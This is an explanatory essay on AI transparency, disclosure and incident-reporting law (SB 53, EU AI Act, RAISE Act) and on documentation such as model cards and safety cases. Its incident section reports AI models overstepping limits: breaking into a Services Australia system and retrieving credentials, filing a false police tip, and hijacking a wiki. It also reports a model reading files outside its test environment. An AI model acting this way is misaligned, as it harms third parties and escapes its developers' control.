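# Algorithm Transparency and Explanation Rules for AI

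## What transparency and explanation rules are for

Transparency rules make the companies and public bodies that build or run AI systems disclose how the systems work and what risks they have found. Explanation rules make them give reasons for particular decisions. Both exist because the people affected by an AI system usually know far less about it than the people who built it. What they need to know varies a great deal between situations. In one, a phone company refuses a customer a contract because an automated credit check rated the customer a poor risk, as happened in the Austrian case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. In another, a developer releases a new general-purpose AI model, which anyone can use to write, program or look things up.

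A customer whose application is refused wants to know that an automated system was involved in the decision, which facts counted against them, whether those facts are right and how to challenge the result. The scoring system's average accuracy is of little use to them. It matters more to the wider public (future applicants and the journalists and campaigners who take up their cause), who want to know how often such scores are wrong and whether they disadvantage some groups more than others. A regulator needs records showing who supplied the score, what data they used and on what legal basis. An expert auditor needs access to the scoring method and real applications to run through it, changing one fact at a time to see whether the result changes.

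Customers of a new model, whether people typing questions or firms building products on it, need to know where it fails. Members of the public, many of whom never chose to use it, have an interest in knowing which dangers the developer tested for and what it found. Governments can use such information when they buy AI, write policy about it and decide where to spend a small enforcement budget, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a study of how the state might govern the most capable models. Auditors need access to the model, time with it and permission to test it. Anyone reading their findings needs to know how deep that access went, who paid for the audit, and whether the developer could restrict what the auditors published.

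No single document will serve all four. The California report therefore treats what to disclose and to whom as separate questions in designing a transparency rule. It often favours disclosure to the public, on the ground that citizens, journalists and academics tend to spot harms before governments do. *Transparent to whom*, a paper on algorithms in public and private organisations, goes further and concludes that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience. On that view, even a complete disclosure achieves nothing unless it reaches someone able to question it.

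### Notice, disclosure and explanation

People use "transparency" for several duties that a drafter has to keep separate. Notice means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, or that one was used in a decision about them. Disclosure means giving general facts about a system or its developer, such as the training data, the tests and the known failures. Explanation means giving the reasons for one output, such as the refusal of a particular contract. Transparency rules cover the first two duties, and explanation rules cover the third.

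The European Union's AI Act groups them all under transparency. *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity* (2024) lists several facets of transparency in the Act, including that people should know when they are interacting with an AI system (notice), that providers should tell the businesses deploying a system what it can and cannot do (disclosure), and that systems should allow appropriate traceability and explainability (at least the groundwork for explanation). Meeting one duty does little to meet the others. A chat window labeled "AI assistant" gives only notice. A long technical report on a credit model will not explain why the model turned down a particular customer, and a perfect account of one refusal cannot show whether the model refuses too many people from one part of town.

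Publishing source code reveals less about a learned model than about a conventional program. In a conventional program, a person wrote the rules, and a patient reader can find the line that rejects anyone with an unpaid bill. A learned model's code contains no such hand-written rules. It sets out how to train the model and do the arithmetic, and much the same code would produce a quite different system from different data. What the model has learned is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. There may be billions of them, and a reader will not find one that stands for "unpaid bill". Researchers can recover some of what a network computes by experimenting on it, rather than by reading its weights. *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) describes a Google photo app that labelled Black people as gorillas. The engineers behind image-recognition failures of this sort had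 total access to their own designs but could not say precisely where the problem arose.

Weights also don't record how the developer obtained the data. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that querying a model cannot reveal whether people consented to the use of their information. It is hard even to establish whether a particular text was in the training data, since a model can memorise a passage without reproducing it. Releasing weights does help expert auditors a good deal, because they can run tests that a closed model does not allow. For this reason the California report treats openness and transparency as related but separate: developers who released their weights had also disclosed more on average, but an open release does not guarantee disclosure.

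### Trust and trustworthiness

The California report makes the common argument that disclosure builds public trust. The British philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks that more trust is the wrong aim. In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she says that the investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted him too much. She distinguishes trust, which other people give or withhold, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the person or institution asking to be trusted and consists of competence, honesty and reliability in a particular matter. She might trust a schoolteacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. Similarly, a customer can sensibly trust a phone company to carry calls but distrust its credit checks.

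The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses in which trust can be warranted. It may be rational, for example because it rests on good evidence, or it may be placed in someone who is in fact trustworthy. Trust can meet one standard without the other, since a careful person can be fooled by a good forgery, and someone who never checks may trust the right person by luck. Rule-makers want both, and the practical sign of having both is that trust rises and falls with how reliable the system or developer is. A disclosure that exposes a bad system, and so lowers trust in it, has therefore worked. An experiment that measures only whether people trust a system more after reading about it can't show whether the disclosure worked.

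Engineers and standards bodies use the words a little differently. *Update Opacity* (2026) uses "reliability" to mean correct functioning over time and "trustworthiness" as a broader term that also includes accountability, privacy and human oversight. It also cites an international standard, ISO/IEC TS 5723, that defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way", which makes checking part of the definition. O'Neill separates being trustworthy from giving others usable evidence of it. That distinction seems more helpful for drafting rules, because a disclosure duty can directly secure only the evidence.

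O'Neill also doubts that transparency builds trust well. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), she observed that trust had seemingly receded as openness advanced. This is weak evidence by her own standards, since she argues in the same lectures that opinion polls are a poor guide to whom people actually trust. She argues much more convincingly that deception destroys trust and that publishing more does little to stop it. People who know that their words will become public may massage them, and a large amount of unsorted material makes a false statement harder to find. Information helps when readers can trace it to a source and check it.

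Her favourite example of good evidence is a shop that takes back socks with no questions asked. The shop risks losing money on returns, so the policy shows confidence in what it sells. A developer's safety report is not comparable evidence if the developer risks nothing by publishing it, but it comes closer if the developer faces a heavy fine should the report prove false.

### From disclosure to warranted trust

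The case for transparency rules, spelled out, is a chain:

1. What the developer or operator discloses is true.
2. Its audience understands it.
3. Someone in that audience can act on it.
4. Developers and operators therefore behave better.
5. People can tell who deserves their trust, and place it accordingly.

Explanation rules rely on the same chain at a smaller scale, where one customer receives the explanation and there is one decision to correct. *Toward Collaborative Transparency*, a chapter of the book *Full Disclosure*, calls the part of the chain that produces change the "action cycle", in which users take in new information and change what they do, and the organisation that disclosed it changes in response.

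Older disclosure laws give reason to worry about whether AI disclosures will be true. Advocates of AI transparency often cite nutrition labels, so Shen and colleagues examined how well American nutrition labels work. In random samples in 1994, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA secured only two court injunctions for misleading labels. A laboratory can at least measure the vitamins in food, but someone who has only a finished AI model can't check many statements about its training data.

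Transparency rules are meant partly to help people understand, but disclosure alone may not do so. American home buyers face some fifty disclosure forms, which overwhelm them and do not curb predatory lending. *Which comes first*, a later essay by O'Neill on trust, notes that many people will not find the information, will find it obscure, or will be unable to judge whether to believe it. Simpler formats and expert intermediaries can help. Car buyers cannot follow the statistics on rollover accidents, but they can easily use a five-star rating that incorporates the probabilities. Shen and colleagues would aim data disclosures at journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can each explain them to many other people.

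People who understand a disclosure also need to be able to act on it. Menu calorie counts and credit card disclosures change behaviour while privacy policies go ignored. Elena Fagotto and Archon Fung, in an article listed by the Ash Center's *Transparency Policy Project*, attribute the difference to simple presentation and real choices. People affected by AI often lack such choices. If every phone company buys the same credit score, a customer refused by one gains nothing by trying another. A buyer who objects to developers training on as much of the internet as they can collect has no alternative if all the leading ones do it. People harmed by someone else's use of a model cannot protect themselves by refusing to buy it.

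Some transparency rules are meant to make disclosers behave better. This works only if disclosers notice how people react to the disclosure, are able to improve, and find that the easiest response is the one the legislator intended, which it may not be. After the United States required labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies run less risk by over-reporting it than by leaving it out. Shen and colleagues expect similar tactics from AI developers, such as relabelling datasets or listing thousands of sources in no useful order.

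Of these premises, the one about action fails most easily. A false disclosure does more damage, because it leads people to trust what they should not, but inspection and penalties can keep disclosures accurate, and intermediaries can help people understand them. A duty to publish does not create a rival product, a right of appeal or an official with power to order a change, so legislators have to provide those separately. Individual choice is also not enough to solve some problems. In *Transparency Policies*, a study of when disclosure laws work, Fung, Graham and colleagues (2007) recall that Congress banned leaded petrol when it could have required labels showing the lead content and left drivers to choose. It did so because a labelling law would have left some neighbourhoods with more lead in their children's blood than others. The same reasoning would count against relying on disclosure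 alone for the gravest risks from AI.

### Seeing a system and holding it to account

Ananny and Crawford take the objection further. They think the whole chain wrongly assumes that seeing inside a system is enough to understand it, and that understanding it is enough to govern it. They list ten ways this fails. Exposure works through shame or pressure, but some organisations are immune to both; data brokers have carried on despite years of criticism. An organisation ordered to open its records can print them all, on hundreds of reams of paper, and leave the investigator to search through them. Even an algorithm's full code, training data and test data would show only how it worked at one moment, because it keeps changing.

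These rest on their view that an algorithmic system is an assemblage of people, code, data and institutional habits, and that looking inside any one component will not explain what the whole does. Even if the credit agency in the phone case published its scoring formula, the refusal might have come from the cut-off that the phone company chose, an out-of-date address in a database, or a rule forbidding shop staff to override the computer. They want investigators to study how the parts of a system work together instead of looking inside a single component.

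Much of this is right, and advocates of transparency have conceded a fair amount of it. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), a project that scores AI developers on how much they disclose, cites Ananny and Crawford for the point that organisations often keep their bad practices unless the public or the government presses them to change. The best reply is that the objection shows disclosure to be insufficient, not useless. The California report calls transparency an instrumental goal, a foundation for accountability that also needs independent verification. Its main historical example is the tobacco industry, which paid for campaigns to cast doubt on the harms of smoking even though its own research had confirmed them. Lawsuits eventually made the evidence public, and the 1998 settlement cost the industry an estimated $200 to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

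Independent studies linking smoking to lung cancer had been public since the 1950s, but publication alone did not stop the tobacco companies. Still, it is hard to see how anyone could have proved deliberate deceit while the companies' research stayed in their own files. Publication alone is also not enough in Los Angeles County, where restaurants display a letter grade for hygiene. The grades come from health inspectors with the authority to enter kitchens, and Fung and colleagues note that the scheme would not work without these inspections.

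A rule can also require disclosure of the kind of facts that Ananny and Crawford care about, not only code and data. A regulator can require the phone company to say who set the cut-off, who may override it and how many customers have complained, and to update its answers whenever the system changes. For each required disclosure, the drafter should be able to name the person who will read it and the power that person has to act on it.

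## Deciding what AI developers must disclose about safety

A company that releases a new AI model implies that the model is safe to release. Someone drafting a transparency rule can work out most of what it should require by asking what a sceptical reader at a regulator or university would need in order to check that claim.

The reader first needs to know what the developer is releasing, to whom and for what uses. A model may be safe enough as a coding assistant on the developer's own servers but unsafe once anyone can download its weights and train away its refusals.

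They also need a list of the dangerous capabilities the developer tested for, such as helping someone make a chemical weapon or breaking into computer networks without human direction. A good list also makes it easy to see what nobody tested. For each capability, the developer should state what result it would count as dangerous, and it should set that threshold before running the test so that it can't choose one just above the score.

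Disclosing how a model was tested matters as much as disclosing the results, because the same result can have different explanations. If a model fails to help a group of novices plan the synthesis of a nerve agent, it may lack the knowledge. But the testers might also have given the novices only one afternoon, or used a version that refuses every question about poisons, even though a determined user could get round those refusals. Readers need to know who took part, how long they had, which tools the model could use and how hard the testers tried to make it succeed.

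When a model shows a dangerous capability, the claim that it is safe depends on its safeguards, such as filters that block certain answers or checks on who may open an account. The developer should describe these safeguards and report how well they held up when experts attacked them. No safeguard stops everything, so the developer should also state what risk remains and why it accepts that risk. Developers have more reason to omit this than any other item, but without it, readers can't tell how the test scores and safeguards support the conclusion that the model is safe.

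The last two items concern the release decision. The developer should say who made it and whether that person or committee had the power to refuse. It should also say what would reverse the decision, such as a published method of defeating the filters or a worse result on a repeat test. If a developer can't name any finding that would make it withdraw the model, the tests probably had little influence on the release.

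Developers already publish some safety information in system cards, and a few have presented it as a safety case, a structured argument with evidence for each step. California, the European Union and New York have each made some of this disclosure compulsory.

### California's SB 53

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill on the most capable AI models, and then commissioned the California report discussed above. The California Legislature later passed *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026.

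The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer and has many more duties. Computing power is an imperfect guide to danger, and because developers often don't disclose how much they used, outsiders may not know which models the law covers. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider whether outsiders can verify who falls under them, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an online collection of AI legislation.

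Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model or a substantially modified one. At a minimum, the report gives the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Only the intended uses and restrictions have much to do with safety. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. It can put all of this in a system card.

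The framework is the centre of the law. Each large frontier developer must write one, publish it and comply with it. It has to describe how the company approaches ten topics, including:

- the thresholds at which it considers a capability potentially catastrophic
- the safeguards it applies, and how it reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- its use of outside evaluators
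- the protection of unreleased weights against theft
- its response to safety incidents
- the risk that a model used internally will get round the company's oversight

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes a biased credit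 model and a chatbot that harms thousands of users one at a time.

A large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. These summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets, and the public can't obtain them under the state's public records law. They matter because the release report is due only when a developer makes a model available to others, so a company could use a powerful model internally for a year without publishing anything about that model.

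SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. It allows redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and security. The Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and a far smaller share for the biggest developers.

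Of the disclosures needed to support the claim "this model is safe to release", the law best covers intended uses and tests. But it requires only summaries of the assessments, which can easily omit how long the novices had or which version of the model they used. The developer's framework must describe how it reviews risk before a release, but the developer doesn't have to say who approved a given model, what risk remains, or what would change its decision.

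### The EU's duties on general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act sets a lower bar for coverage and sends most of the information to the regulator. Article 53 gives providers of general-purpose models four duties:

1. Keep technical documentation on the model, its training and its test results, and supply it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, or to national authorities.
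2. Give businesses that build products on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do.
3. Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
4. Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, including by attacking them as an adversary would, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

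These articles are short and general. A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts submitted to the Commission in July 2025, adds detail. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the articles. Most leading Western developers signed it, but Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The code's transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, which breaks the first two duties into separate items. It covers the model's architecture and size, its release date and licence, its intended uses, how the provider obtained and filtered the training data, and how much computing power and energy the training used. The form specifies which items are for the AI Office, which are for national authorities and which are for businesses building on the model. The code encourages companies to consider publishing parts of the form but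 does not require it.

The Commission's template for the training-data summary groups sources into public datasets, licensed data, material scraped from the web, user data and synthetic data. For scraped material, a large provider lists the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken. A newspaper therefore has a fair chance of finding its site on the list, while a small blog may well not appear. The list doesn't show which articles the developer used.

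The safety chapter comes closest to covering the whole argument for a release. Before putting a model with systemic risk on the market, a signatory sends the AI Office a model report. The report describes the model, the evaluations and the safeguards, and justifies in detail why the remaining systemic risk is acceptable. It also explains how the company decided to proceed and under what foreseeable conditions the justification would no longer hold. SB 53 doesn't require these last items. The full report goes to the AI Office, but the company has to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

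The duties began to apply on August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, and order a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the duties or for giving incorrect or misleading answers to its requests. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

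### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was originally tougher than California's law but now resembles it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, she signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

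The original text of New York's RAISE Act covered models that passed the 10^26 threshold and cost more than $100 million in computing to train. The final version adopts California's definition of a covered model and replaces much of the rest with California's wording, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Large developers are now defined by revenue, with a threshold of $500 million according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). They must publish a safety framework and release reports much like those California requires. The agreed changes also cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

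New York differs mainly in its deadlines and its regulator. Developers must notify the state within 72 hours of identifying a qualifying safety incident, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, which cites the governor's press release. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can make rules under it. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power to expand what developers must disclose. The New York office could use its rulemaking power to require the details of test methods that the statutes leave out.

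The table compares the three laws for the largest developers. "Code" marks items from the EU's voluntary code rather than the Act.

| Item | California SB 53 | EU AI Act | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | Public | Regulator on request, and businesses building on the model | Public |
| Safety framework | Public | Regulator (code); public summary where necessary | Public |
| Dangerous capabilities tested, and results | Public, in summary | Regulator; public summary where necessary (code) | Public, in summary |
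| Safeguards | Public, in general terms | Regulator; public summary where necessary (code) | Public, in general terms |
| Remaining risk and why it is acceptable | No separate duty | Regulator (code) | No separate duty |
| How the company decided to release | General process only, public | Regulator (code) | General process only, public |
| What would reverse the decision | No duty | Regulator (code) | No duty |
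| Training data | Not in SB 53; a separate state law covers it | Public summary | No duty |
| Risk from internal use | Regulator only, usually every three months | No separate periodic report | Regulator only |
| Serious incidents | Regulator only, within 15 days | Regulator only, without undue delay; 2 to 15 days (code) | Regulator only, within 72 hours |

### Reporting incidents

Unlike a release report, which describes what a developer expected, an incident report describes what went wrong. California law requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The EU code sets its deadline by the type of harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure,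 five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. Two cases from 2026 suggest how these deadlines compare with what companies do voluntarily.

In June, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards on its public products. One task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures and broke into a statistics service run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI said the model ran commands and retrieved internal files and credentials but did not access any individual's records (quoted in Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*).

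Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed the breach, which took place on June 19, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by August 12. On September 10, the company emailed Services Australia's inbox for public tip-offs, and staff found the message the following afternoon. The email was sent 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew about it. Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) reports Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's criticism of the delay.

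The second case did less harm. Anthropic had told its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the message was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached detectives. The police learned of it on October 7, 81 days after the model filled in the form, when Anthropic told them. Two days later the company publicly described this type of behaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

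Both delays look very long compared with the statutory periods, but the comparison needs care because the legal deadlines generally run from discovery. Counting from August 12, a 72-hour deadline in the Medicare case would have expired on August 15 and a 15-day deadline on August 27, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email. The same calculation is impossible for the Philadelphia tip because Fortune's report does not include the date Anthropic found it.

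California's reporting deadline also probably would not have applied to either event. SB 53 counts four things as critical safety incidents: tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody has reported a death or injury in either case, or damage close to $1 billion. New York's law was not yet in force. A drafter who thinks the Australian government should have heard within days therefore needs a wider definition that covers any unauthorised access to someone else's computer system.

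The laws also send reports of these cases to the wrong place. Reporting a flaw in Services Australia's server to authorities in Sacramento, Brussels or New York does not alert Services Australia, which is the organisation that can fix it. Telling the affected organisation promptly seems to me the more urgent duty, and it doesn't require telling the public at once. Anthropic notified each government agency involved in its October cases but did not name the organisations in its report, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

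OpenAI explained that it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post on the case, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The company now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Despite the wait, its first message was inaccurate. That September email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but the company's statement later that month listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. SB 53 sensibly has developers file an initial report on time and lets them amend it as they learn more.

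A reporting deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident doesn't make the developer discover it sooner. In the Medicare case, up to 54 of the 83 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a break-in by one of its models in January 2026 that the company found only in August. Its first search covered about 141,000 test transcripts and missed the relevant ones. A second covered roughly 481 million, using simple signs of internet access to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no further cases as serious. Searching on that scale is evidently possible. Because a company that searches less often has fewer incidents to report, a law could require developers to keep their logs and search them at set intervals.

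One company's disclosure can also prompt another to look for problems of its own. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, according to a letter to Anthropic from members of Congress published by the Office of Rep. Casar. But companies are less forthcoming when disclosure is voluntary. OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which its agents hijacked a German wiki, only after Reuters had reported it, according to Fortune (2026). The company argued that the industry lacks a standard for disclosing such behaviour, which is largely true and a good reason to legislate one.

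### Publishing rules that the companies wrote

Critics often object that these laws only make companies publish rules they wrote themselves. The objection applies most clearly to SB 53. An analysis for the California State Assembly called its approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than that of the vetoed SB 1047. The law lists the topics that a framework must address but leaves the content to the company. A developer could comply even if it set its threshold for dangerous weapons knowledge so high that no model would ever reach it. The penalties may even encourage companies to write vague frameworks, because a promise to "consider appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a promise to withhold any model that passes a named test.

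SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, and the Attorney General can seek penalties for a breach even if nobody was hurt. Employees can report a breach to the Attorney General and are protected against retaliation, which matters because outsiders would seldom notice one. A company that weakens its rules must publish the change and explain its reasons, but it has 30 days to do so, so the new rules can be in use for weeks before outsiders learn of them.

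This answers the objection for broken promises but not for weak ones. The AI Act does more about weak promises because Article 55 requires providers to reduce systemic risk regardless of their own frameworks, and the Commission can order them to act. A legislature unwilling to go that far could still require each framework to specify thresholds that an outsider can check and the post responsible for the release decision. It could also require developers to publish amendments before they take effect.

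## Choosing the form of a disclosure

California's SB 53 allows a company to put its release report in a system card but does not set the card's length or layout, which largely determine who can use it. A customer typing a question will read one line on the screen, while an official deciding whether to order a model off the market may need a long technical argument. Longer forms hold more evidence, but they take more work to write and keep current, and fewer people can follow them.

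### Notices and labels

A notice or label usually has a single field, such as "AI-generated image", and anyone who can read can use it.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has made some notices compulsory since August 2, 2026. It distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system or have one developed and supply it under their own name, from deployers, who use a system professionally. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out four duties:

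1. Providers must design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious.
2. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can read and detect. Tools that only help with standard editing are exempt.
3. Deployers of systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits must tell the people exposed to them.
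4. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty for text does not apply if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

All four duties have exceptions for law enforcement, and special rules cover artistic and satirical deepfakes. People must receive the information clearly, no later than when they first encounter the system or its output. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

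Disclosure duties depend on who makes or shares an image and why. Wery (2026), in *Intelligence artificielle : à partir du 2 août 2026, la transparence devient obligatoire*, recalls the AI-generated picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket, which circulated on social media for months. An advertising agency that made such a picture today would have to label it. A private person who made it for fun would not count as a deployer, and neither would a social network that only spread it. The provider of the image generator would still have to mark the file, but viewers might never see a label. The European Commission encourages platforms to preserve such marks but cannot require it under Article 50.

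The Act's only grace period for these duties has just ended. Systems on the market before August 2 had until December 2, 2026 to start marking their output, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The delay applied only to marking. A chatbot that also generated pictures could wait to mark them but had to identify itself as AI from August, as William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* explains. The maximum fine for a breach is the same as for breaching the duties on general-purpose models.

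The wording of a notice rarely changes, so it takes little work to maintain. Machine-readable marks take more, because people crop, compress and screenshot images, which can remove the marks. The EU's voluntary code on marking therefore calls for providers to use several layers, so that a watermark hidden in a picture may survive if someone strips the data attached to the file.

Notices usually fail because people stop noticing them. Once labels become common, readers may also assume that anything without one is genuine.

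### Datasheets for datasets

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed documenting training data with a datasheet, like those that list the operating limits of electronic components. The paper first circulated in 2018 and appeared in its final form in 2021. The datasheet is a list of questions in seven groups: why the creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected the data, how they cleaned and labelled it, what uses suit it, how they distribute it and who maintains it. The questions include whether the people in the data consented and how to report an error. Gebru and colleagues wanted the creators to answer by hand, partly so that they would think about the questions.

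A datasheet mainly helps developers decide whether to train on a dataset, or auditors trace a fault back to it. Keeping the datasheet current takes little work for a fixed collection of medical scans, but more when the data keeps changing, such as when a developer collects new web pages every month or deletes records at people's request.

A datasheet works best when one team has collected one dataset for a known purpose. Developers of the largest models combine material from many sources, and they have commercial and legal reasons to say little about it. Their system cards tend to describe the data in a few sentences. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, covers training data in less than a page. It lists kinds of source (public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models), names the company's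 web crawler and mentions filtering. Someone filling in a datasheet from it could not give the amount of data, the mix of languages or the name of any dataset.

### Model cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) as a record of one or two pages with nine sections: basic details, intended use, relevant factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. Their main innovation was to ask developers to break down results by group and by combinations of groups. One of their examples, a program that detects smiles in photographs, had separate error rates for older and younger men and women. A single average could have hidden poor performance for older men.

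The reader of a model card is typically a programmer choosing a model for a product. Model cards became routine on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, where a card usually combines free text with structured data such as the licence and language. Many cards contain little information. Liang and colleagues examined about 32,000 of them in *What's documented in AI?* (2024) and found that developers filled in the training section most often and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often, although someone choosing a model particularly needs to know about limitations and evaluation.

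A developer should rerun the tests and revise the card with each new version of the model. Otherwise, the card shows accurate results for a version readers can no longer use, which is harder to spot than a blank field.

### System cards

A system card covers the model and the filters, instructions and access rules around it, which can matter as much as the model's weights. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable is open to everyone and blocks more requests about biology and computer security, while Mythos is for vetted users. Anthropic tested one or the other depending on the question and commits to saying which. But it describes Mythos as having "more permissive safeguards" in one passage and "no safeguards" in another, and this difference affects how readers should interpret a refusal rate.

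The September card has grown well beyond the earlier proposals:

| Original proposal | Anthropic's September 2026 system card |
|---|---|
| One or two pages for a model card | More than 200 pages |
| Intended and unsuitable uses | A reference to a separate usage policy |
| Sources, consent, make-up and upkeep of the data, in a datasheet | Less than a page on training data |
| Results broken down by group | About seven pages on political bias, social bias and elections |
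| Ethical considerations and caveats | About 30 pages on catastrophic risks, and further chapters on computer security and misuse |
| No equivalent | About 50 pages on whether the model behaves as intended, and 27 on its possible welfare |

Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 contains far more evidence about dangerous capabilities than Mitchell's team envisaged, and some of it is unflattering. Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw to read files outside its test environment. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". The card has much less information about what went into the model.

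System cards suit other developers, safety researchers, regulators and a few journalists. Even these specialists struggle with the length. A card Anthropic published in June ran to 319 pages, and the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* acknowledges skipping parts of it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, published in November, Mowshowitz (2026) concentrates on what is new in each card. A developer could help such readers by opening every card with a list of what has changed since the last one, including any tests it has dropped.

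Keeping a card accurate takes continual work. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after publishing it, because figures in three sections had the wrong model's name on them. In September, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health test because it had configured the test wrongly. Both companies published dated lists of their changes. Without such a list, someone who had quoted the old health scores would have had no way to learn they were wrong.

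### Safety cases

A safety case spells out the reasoning behind a decision to release a model, which readers of a system card often have to work out for themselves from hundreds of results. It starts with a claim, such as "this model is safe enough to offer to the public", and divides it into smaller claims. For each one, it gives the evidence and the assumptions that connect that evidence to the claim. Engineers used safety cases long before AI developers did. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil and gas installations after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

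The main reader is a regulator or an independent expert with time to challenge each step of the argument. Keeping the argument up to date takes a lot of work because one change can undermine several steps. For example, a developer that gives its model internet access has to revisit every claim that relied on the model being offline. Anthropic handles part of this problem by publishing a separate risk report and using each new model's system card to update the report's claims and core argument. This avoids repetition, but a reader needs both documents to follow the reasoning.

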